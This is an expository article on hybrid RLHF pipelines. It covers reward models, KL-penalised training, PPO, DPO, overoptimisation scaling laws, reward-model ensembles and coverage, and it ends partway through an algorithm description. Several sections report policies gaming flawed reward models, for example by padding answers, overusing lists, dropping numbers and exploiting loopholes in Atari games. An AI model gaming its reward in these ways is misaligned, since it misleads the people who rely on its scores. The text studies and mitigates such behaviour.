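# Hybrid training pipelines: fine-tuning on a reward model, then refining with rounds of human feedback

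## Reward models, human judgments and why a pipeline uses both

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. In a hybrid pipeline, developers then collect new human judgments of the trained model's outputs and use them to correct it, often over several rounds. Pipelines use both because a reward model can score millions of responses using only computation, but it makes errors that training exploits. Human judgments reflect what people want more closely, but collecting each one takes someone's time.

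Before applying RLHF to language, researchers used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's preferences. They later applied it to summarising text, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT models established the three-step recipe that most later work starts from. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how, by 2026, RLHF had become one part of post-training, the work that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, for instance, a mathematics problem. Such checks capture only a narrow notion of quality, and a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) concludes that human preferences remain necessary for tasks where quality is subjective or depends on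 context.

### The parts of the pipeline

Initial training teaches a model to continue text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert prompted one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with unrelated fragments of web pages, including a deadline under a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

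The first fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on their example answers, using about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The resulting model, called the starting model here, answers in the right format but has had no preference training. From this point on, researchers call the language model a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is a response to a prompt, and training changes the probabilities.

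Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single ideal answer. It is often easier to say which of two answers is better, a judgment called a comparison. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, in which models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source.

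People could also rate each response on a scale. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that putting responses in order takes less effort than giving exact scores, and that ranking N responses yields N(N−1)/2 comparisons, while rating them yields only N data points. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. However, *RLHF Deciphered* also cites earlier work by Kreutzer and colleagues in which agreement between annotators was no better for comparisons than for ratings.

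The reward model is usually a language model too. Developers remove its final layer, which predicts the next token, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. To connect scores with human choices they need a rule that turns two scores into a probability, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

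$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. Then e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, so the probability that A is preferred to B is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 82%. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference matters. Since a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by shifting all scores until their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

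Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training narrows or reverses the gap between the two scores.

The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect one scale of quality. But annotators differ in expertise and values, and a single score averages over them. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this average may match no individual annotator's preferences.

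In a cross-validation experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models therefore matched a labeller's choices about as often as another labeller did, which leaves little room for a higher figure on this test, but they still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong.

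Chaudhari and colleagues give two reasons for using a reward model in place of human judgments. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every response it tries, which a comparison does not provide, and collecting feedback from people throughout training would cost too much. The approach assumes that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, so a given number of labels should bring a reward model closer to its target than it would bring the policy. A reward model can also be much smaller than the policy it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion, partly because training a reward model at the larger size proved unstable.

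### Reward minus distance

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy for the highest possible score. In practice nearly every method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise over } \pi: \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the policy, x a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy, and π_ref the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's responses. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It is computed by drawing many responses from the policy, dividing each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference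 model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the weight of the divergence relative to the reward.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives each of the two earlier responses, which scored 2.0 and 0.5, half the time.

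| β | Probability of the higher-scoring response | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 50% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 62% | 1.43 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 82% | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1.93 | 0.50 |

A smaller β allows more reward but lets the model move further from the starting model. The solution also shows that this training reweights the responses the starting model can already produce, so a response it almost never gives stays rare unless its score is very high.

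In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The choice of β is a compromise with no standard value, and Liu and colleagues note that tuning it can materially affect how the final model behaves. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model but doesn't correct them.

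### Three ways to use preferences

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT and many later systems. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. The update then makes responses that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected reward, and a clipping rule limits how far probabilities can move in one update. PPO takes a lot of compute and memory because it uses the policy, reference model, reward model and value function together and must generate new text throughout training. The reward also arrives only at the end of a complete response, which makes it hard to tell which words contributed to it.

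Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy. For each prompt, the model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The method is simple and works with almost any model, but every answer requires n generations. A larger n raises the chance that the candidates include a very good response, but also the chance that they include one that scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model, and choosing by score does not distinguish between the two. Several methods turn best-of-n into training by using the reward model's ranking of the candidates to fine-tune the policy.

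Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and ran it backwards: if the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison both responses answer the same prompt, so that extra term cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities the two language models can compute:

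$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\,|\,x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\big]$$

Here y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the other one, and s(y) is the reward that the policy's own probabilities imply for a response. Training averages the loss over all comparisons. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both values of s are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two values of s, it can fall even when both responses become less likely. Lambert explains that DPO often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one faster, and that it is not well understood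 where the lost probability goes.

The three methods differ in which model produced the responses that people judged. On-policy data is feedback on responses sampled from the policy being trained, while off-policy data is feedback on responses from an earlier version of that policy or from another model. DPO in its original form uses a fixed set of comparisons, so its data becomes outdated as the policy changes. In PPO, only the sampling is on-policy. It samples from the current policy at every step, but a reward model scores those responses, and the human judgments behind the scores are as old as the reward model.

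Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether preference data comes from the model being trained. Lambert reports that in November 2024 the Tülu 3 team found that the data needed to include some responses from that model. A year later, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams had success with pairs in which a large model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote every preferred response and a very small one, Qwen 3 0.6B, wrote every rejected response. They say the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote it. None of these datasets settles the question for human feedback, because their preferences were synthetic, based either on another model's ratings or simply on the size of the model that wrote the text.

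### The two-stage procedure

A hybrid pipeline puts these parts in the following order.

1. Sample responses from the starting model, have people compare them, and fit a reward model to the comparisons.
2. Train the policy against the reward model with a KL penalty, and stop before overoptimisation sets in, the point at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.
3. Sample responses from the policy that results.
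4. Ask people to compare, rate or correct those responses.
5. Update the policy, either by refitting the reward model on the new judgments and training against it again, or by training on the judgments themselves with DPO or a similar method.
6. Go back to step 3, for as long as the gains justify the labels.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the first stage, and each pass through steps 3 to 5 is a round. The terms vary between authors. Liu and colleagues, for example, use "two-stage RLHF" to mean fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it, both of which happen in the first stage here.

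A single round of RLHF ends at step 2, and InstructGPT came close to a single round. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that collecting comparisons and training the policy "can be iterated continuously", but most of their comparisons came from models with only supervised fine-tuning, and some from policies already trained with PPO. Even with this limited iteration, their labellers preferred responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. These human judgments set a high bar for showing that further rounds are worth paying for.

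Further rounds of human feedback are needed because the first stage creates a mismatch. The reward model learns from comparisons of the starting model's responses, but training then moves the policy towards high-scoring text that was rare or absent in those comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy on one distribution of responses does not guarantee accuracy on another, and here the second distribution results from a search for high scores. A reward model can match human choices well on average and still fail on the responses that training favours. The 72.4% accuracy that Ouyang and colleagues measured cannot rule this out, because a test on held-out comparisons gives little evidence about responses nobody has compared.

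Chaudhari and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of reward scores. The starting model's responses mostly earn low rewards, so the reward model has seen few good ones, and its scores diverge from human preferences on high-reward responses, the kind a trained policy produces. New comparisons of the current policy's responses supply the missing examples. Chaudhari and colleagues judge the procedure effective but "expensive and time-consuming", and most of the expense is in paying and training annotators.

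### Two meanings of direct human feedback

Step 5 allows two kinds of update, and the literature uses the language of direct or online human feedback for both.

In one usage, "direct" feedback means that people judge the current policy's responses. Developers still use these judgments to retrain a reward model in each round before they train the policy again. Chaudhari and colleagues call this iterated or online RLHF. The method is attractive because a few thousand new comparisons update a reward model that then scores far more responses, but any new error in the reward model affects those scores too.

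In the other usage, feedback is direct when it is used to train the policy without a reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* has a section on such methods, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as a "more direct" use of human preference data for the same reason. DPO on a three-year-old set of comparisons counts as direct in this sense, even though nobody has judged anything the current policy wrote. Other direct methods include feeding numerical ratings straight into a reinforcement-learning algorithm, fine-tuning the policy on responses that people have rewritten, and using written criticism, which identifies what was wrong with a response as well as that it was worse. Chaudhari and colleagues cite a summarisation study in which written feedback took labellers only about three times as long as a comparison.

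The two usages overlap because, as Lambert stresses, DPO also fits a reward function, which it stores in the policy's own probabilities. In practice, an explicit reward model can score prompts and responses that nobody has judged, rightly or wrongly, and the policy can train on those scores, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset never samples them. Chaudhari and colleagues doubted in 2024 that methods without an explicit reward model would extend to unfamiliar prompts. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a separate reward model can have the advantage when labels are scarce or the assumptions about preferences are wrong, while DPO suits cases where the policy network can represent the preferences well. Hybrid pipelines use feedback in both senses, sometimes in the same round.

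Many experiments on repeated rounds of human feedback use a simulated annotator, a large reward model or language model that supplies the judgments in place of people, because it is cheap and not subject to fatigue. Such models also supply the judgments in most of the popular datasets for DPO now. These experiments can show how an algorithm behaves when feedback is consistent, but their results apply to human feedback only to the extent that the simulated annotator agrees with people. Known biases limit this agreement. For example, GPT-4, a common choice of judge, favours longer answers and answers that resemble its own.

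## Training against a fixed reward model and where its gains stop

The first stage of a hybrid pipeline trains the policy against a fixed reward model. The true quality of the policy's outputs improves at first, then declines as the policy overoptimises against that model. Peak quality is the limit of what the first stage can achieve without new human judgments.

### Why the scores become unreliable

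A reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus an error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a simple case in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Any gain in score then splits between the two in proportion to their variances. If the variance of quality is three times that of the error, a policy whose average score rises by 4 points has improved in true quality by 3. Quality rises less than the score but never falls, so errors of this kind cannot explain overoptimisation on their own.

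The fall comes from errors in the reward model that grow as the policy moves away from the responses people compared. Suppose longer answers in the data were usually better because they contained more information. The reward model can fit such data well by rewarding length. Training then makes long answers more likely, and the policy soon writes answers longer than any that people compared, many of them padded. The reward model still scores these highly, so the next update increases length again. Nobody judges the new answers, so nothing corrects the mistake. Gao and colleagues report this problem in the InstructGPT setting, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

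Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models trained on the same human comparisons differ on unfamiliar responses. They trained 25 reward models of each size, changing only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, those with 3 billion parameters were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

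### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Researchers had run into the problem in video games several years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) normally collected comparisons of short video clips throughout training. To test whether the timing mattered, they also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. A program simulated the human labels, about 5,500 per game, by choosing whichever clip earned more real reward.

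Agents trained this way performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley sequence endlessly. The first clips came from an agent that moved at random and probably won very few points, so they would have contained little evidence about the value of scoring. Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent meets change as it learns, so a reward model fitted at the start captures only part of the true reward. They conclude that people need to give feedback during training, not just before it.

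Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, then took the reward model from their best run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The frozen models had learned from 6,800 labels, again simulated from the game score, and should have made the task easier. But the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed.

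A reward model that had guided one agent to success therefore misled the next, which behaved differently while learning the game. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they froze the feedback. With continuing labels, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as predicted reward rose, but annotators could mark down a bad behavior as soon as it became common. Neither Atari experiment used a KL penalty, so these agents could drift much further from their starting policy than a language model usually does.

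### The laws of overoptimisation

To find out how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its true quality stops improving, researchers need to measure that quality at many points in many training runs. Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a simulated annotator and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, without a KL penalty, and tracked the simulated annotator's score.

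True reward rose and then fell, following a different formula for each method. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here R is the gain in true reward over the starting model, in standard deviations of the simulated annotator's scores. The constant a describes how quickly optimisation raises true reward, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it held.

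An invented example shows the shape of the reinforcement-learning law, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2.

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.39 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 10 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |
| 25 | 625 | −1.09 |

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak at ln d = a/b − 1, which is 2 in this example, so d is 7.4. By 403 nats the whole gain is gone, and further training leaves the policy worse than the starting model. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so stopping at 25 nats, less than half the divergence at the peak, loses only 6% of the best possible gain. The peak is very sensitive to b. If a better reward model lowered b to 0.15, the peak would move to 403 nats and the gain there would double to about 3.0.

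In the experiments, larger reward models lowered b. For reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, while a stayed nearly constant. More data also helped, but less predictably. Reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved, the larger ones generally faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. Gao and colleagues caution that some of their other internal results contradict the finding that small and large models share this threshold, so 2,000 is a rough guide.

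Policy size mattered less than the choice of optimisation method. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a safe limit in nats for one method is a poor guide to the limit for the other.

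Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true reward. Correcting the training objective for response length did not remove the effect.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one: the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

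$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. They treat training as picking the best from a set of responses whose qualities follow a normal distribution. The expected best of n such draws grows only with the square root of ln n. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the rest, so they cannot support more selection than that. The limit on K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. A lower limit wastes data, and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

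Adding more data of the same kind therefore increases the achievable gain only slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by about 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated annotator, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The law fitted the results far better than growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root. For the smallest reward model, however, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

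Their tests selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the responses' quality, and it does not cover data collection that adapts to earlier results. Later rounds of feedback do adapt to earlier results, so the limit does not directly apply to them. However, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that the gains from repeated rounds also began to level off after about three rounds.

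### Penalties and early stopping

Developers can try to delay or avoid the fall in true reward without paying for new labels. The cheapest options, early stopping and a KL penalty, both limit how far the policy moves. They had the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments. True reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty, so a penalty only ended progress sooner. But Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance, although training may take more steps to get there. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, which may account for the difference.

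*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, PPO did much better with a KL penalty than without one. But a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation also limits real improvement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a simulated annotator and reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which significantly reduced the policy's final performance.

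The 2025 work on pessimistic reward models instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it no longer scores unfamiliar responses too highly, and reports that PPO then needs no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could move further from its starting point where the reward is trustworthy. This depends on the reward model being pessimistic about the right responses, which can only be checked with outside judgments of the new responses.

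Even in theory, the protection a KL penalty gives depends on how extreme the reward model's errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are vanishingly rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are less rare. With light tails, loosening the penalty can produce arbitrarily large true improvement. With heavy tails, a policy can raise its average reward without limit by shifting a little probability onto a few enormously overrated responses, which adds little KL divergence and leaves true quality unchanged. Kwa and colleagues report that the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is reassuring for current practice, but they expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

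Staying close to the reference model can also cause problems later in training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first offline, on a fixed dataset, and then online against the average score of three small reward models. More conservative offline training made reward exploitation worse in the online step, although developers usually assume it makes that step safer. The online step used no human feedback, but the result is a reason not to treat a small KL divergence at the end of one stage as evidence that the next will be safe.

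### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, so that a response cannot score highly by exploiting a mistake that only one of them makes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining five scores, which were taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, the last two methods showed no overoptimisation, even with 25% of labels reversed, while the mean overoptimised on the noisy labels. In PPO, the same two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough, one-twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and caused no notable loss of performance.

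These results came from a simulated annotator. Eisenstein and colleagues fitted their ensembles to human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. They scored outputs with a larger reward model fitted to the same human data. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked best. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, however, training against even the best ensembles sometimes lowered the larger model's scores.

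The remaining failures were mistakes that every reward model in the ensemble made. The models had all learned from the same comparisons and generalized from them in the same way. About 8% of the responses in the assistant data used a list format, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, except when the reward models scored factual accuracy. The policy then learned to write short summaries that left out numbers, since making fewer claims left less room for error.

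The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

When reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 50.5%. In one audit, Afrin and Shihab (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026) found that four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five models each scored up to 32 candidate answers to mathematics problems, and a program checked which answers were correct. Selecting answers with the full ensemble instead of a single model raised the share that were correct by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). There was clearer evidence that the ensemble reduced overstatement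 in the scores. No weighting scheme they tried reliably beat a plain average.

Adding reward models to an ensemble cannot fix a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the optimal policy for the ensemble's average reward, including any bias in that average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that an ensemble of quite different models can also fail. Its reward was the average judgment of four language models from different families, one of them the model in training. Accuracy on grade-school math problems improved at first, then declined under extended training while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

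### When to stop and ask people

Developers cannot use the reward model's score to decide when to stop, because it rises both before and after quality peaks. KL divergence is more useful, but only if developers have calibrated a limit in an earlier run. If quality peaks at around 50 nats in a pilot run, that figure is a reasonable guide for another run with the same method and a reward model of similar size and data. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, which suggests that a smaller, cheaper policy could serve for the pilot, though two sizes are limited evidence.

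A second reward model can help detect overoptimisation during training. Lambert describes splitting the preference data in half, training the policy against a reward model fitted to one half, and scoring it with a reward model fitted to the other. A widening gap between the scores means the policy is exploiting features peculiar to the first model. The check tends to understate the problem when both models share pretraining. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, evaluation by a language model that had never seen the preference data showed more overoptimisation than evaluation by the judge fitted to that data.

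Disagreement within an ensemble works similarly and has the same blind spot. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal an error common to all of them. Suppose every reward model adds one point to answers written as lists. The scores are the same as if lists were one point better, so disagreement stays low either way. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that training can safely continue, though rising disagreement is a good reason to ask for human feedback.

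Simple statistics can catch some shared errors. Developers can measure the length of responses, the share with lists and the amount of copied text, then compare these figures with those for the responses people preferred in the original data. The jump in lists from 8% to about half would have stood out early. These checks find only the habits someone thought to measure, and a large change is not always bad.

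The most direct signal is a held-out human win rate, which is how often people prefer the current policy's responses to the starting model's on prompts not used in training. It can reveal errors that all the reward models share, although people also make mistakes and sometimes approve answers that only look right. But measuring it precisely takes many comparisons. With 400, a measured win rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Telling 65% from 62% takes about 2,000 for each saved version of the policy, which is also about how many Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they learned anything useful.

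Developers rarely need that much precision. If the curve is as flat near its peak as in the example above, neighbouring versions differ little in quality, and people only need to detect a clear decline. A sensible procedure is to save versions at regular intervals of KL divergence, run the automatic checks on all of them, and have people compare a few widely spaced ones when a check gives a warning or the budget runs out. If the comparisons show no clear difference, the version with the lower divergence is safer. Once developers have decided to stop, they can add these comparisons to the training data for the first round of human feedback, as long as they collect fresh ones to evaluate the resulting policy.

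## What a flawed reward model saves when human feedback follows

Once training against the reward model has reached its peak, people have to judge new responses. Developers could skip this training and have people judge the starting model's responses instead. In theory, training first helps because it changes which responses people see. A policy trained on imperfect rewards usually writes good responses more often than the starting model does, so human judgments give developers more information about the responses that matter.

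*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument for reward models of unknown quality. Such a model might come from the same task in another language, a large language model acting as judge, or a formula that measures how closely a summary matches an expert's.

### Coverage

The argument depends on coverage, which is how well the responses sampled for feedback include those the best policy would give. "Best" here means highest in value, the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient:

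$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\,|\,x)}{\pi(y\,|\,x)}\right]$$

Here π* is the best policy and π is the sampling policy, which generates the responses people judge. The coverage coefficient is the average, over responses drawn from π*, of each response's probability under π* divided by its probability under π. It is 1 when the two policies are identical. It is large, meaning coverage is poor, when π* often produces responses that π almost never produces.

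Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.5. The reward model overrates response 2 and underrates response 3, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward model's score | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Probability under the reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Probability after training on the wrong scores | 32% | 65% | 3% |
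| Probability under the best policy | 43% | 32% | 26% |

Sampling from the reference model gives a coefficient of 8.0. Response 3 accounts for 6.7 of that, because the best policy produces it 26 times as often as the reference model does. Sampling from the policy trained on the wrong scores gives a coefficient of 3.2. That policy still produces response 3 far too rarely, but nearly three times as often as the reference model does.

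Coverage matters because it appears in bounds on how much a policy can learn from a fixed set of labels. Huang and colleagues use an earlier result for an offline method called RPO. With n comparisons of responses from the sampling policy, the trained policy's value falls short of the best by at most about

$$e^{2R}\,\frac{C(\pi)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where R is the range of the true reward. Halving the coefficient therefore gives the same bound with a quarter of the labels. In the example the coefficient falls by a factor of about 2.5, so about six times fewer labels give the same bound.

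This example illustrates how a bound behaves but does not predict how much feedback would be saved in practice. With R equal to 2 and the other constants set to one, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 would take about three million comparisons, even from the better policy, which is far more than anyone would need to choose among three responses. Actual errors can be far below the bound and may not shrink in proportion to it when coverage improves.

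### Why a better policy usually covers more

Developers cannot calculate the coefficient, since they do not know the best policy. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL penalty ties it to something they can estimate, the sampling policy's value. With J for value,

$$C(\pi) \;\le\; 1 + \kappa\,\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

where κ is a constant of roughly e^(2R/β). As a policy's value approaches the best possible, its coefficient must approach 1. In the example, the reference model has a value of 0.11, the policy trained on the wrong scores 0.21, and the best policy 0.37. Training on flawed scores closed about two-fifths of the gap and improved coverage as well.

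The result depends on the penalty. Without one, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response. A policy that always gives the second-highest-scoring response may earn almost as much reward, but its coefficient is infinite because it never gives the highest-scoring one. With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over several responses, and any policy that omits one of them loses value.

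However, this is only an upper bound, and in the example it is very loose. It limits the coefficient to about 960 for the policy trained on the wrong scores and about 1,580 for the reference model, while the actual coefficients are 3.2 and 8.0. With a bound this loose, a policy of higher value can still have worse coverage.

For example, if the reward model's scores are changed to 0, 1 and 0, it scores response 2 correctly but rates the best response no higher than the worst. Training on these scores raises the policy's value to 0.24, but the policy writes response 3 only 0.6% of the time. The coefficient rises to 11.1, which is worse than the reference model's. According to the bound, learning now requires nearly twice as many labels as it would with samples from the reference model.

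How much human feedback a flawed reward model saves depends on the kind of mistake it makes. If it overrates a mediocre response, the policy writes that response often, so people can correct the error, although this wastes some of their judgments. If it underrates an excellent response that was already rare, people may never see that response.

### Using flawed rewards until human data is better

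Huang and colleagues base an algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), on the link between value and coverage. It starts with several flawed reward models and the best policy for each, which an ideal first stage would produce. Which of these policies are good is unknown at the start and has to be determined from human comparisons.

TPO divides the comparisons into blocks. A fixed share of each block goes to an ordinary online learning method, which samples from its own current policy and acts as a safeguard in case all the reward models are poor. For the rest of the block, TPO repeats the following steps.

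1. Fit a new reward model to all the human comparisons so far and use it to estimate the value of each flawed model's policy. Add a bonus that is larger for policies with few comparisons, so that each gets a fair trial.
2. Train another policy offline on all the human comparisons, and estimate its value cautiously.
3. Choose the policy with the highest estimate. It writes one response, the reference model writes another, and a person compares them.

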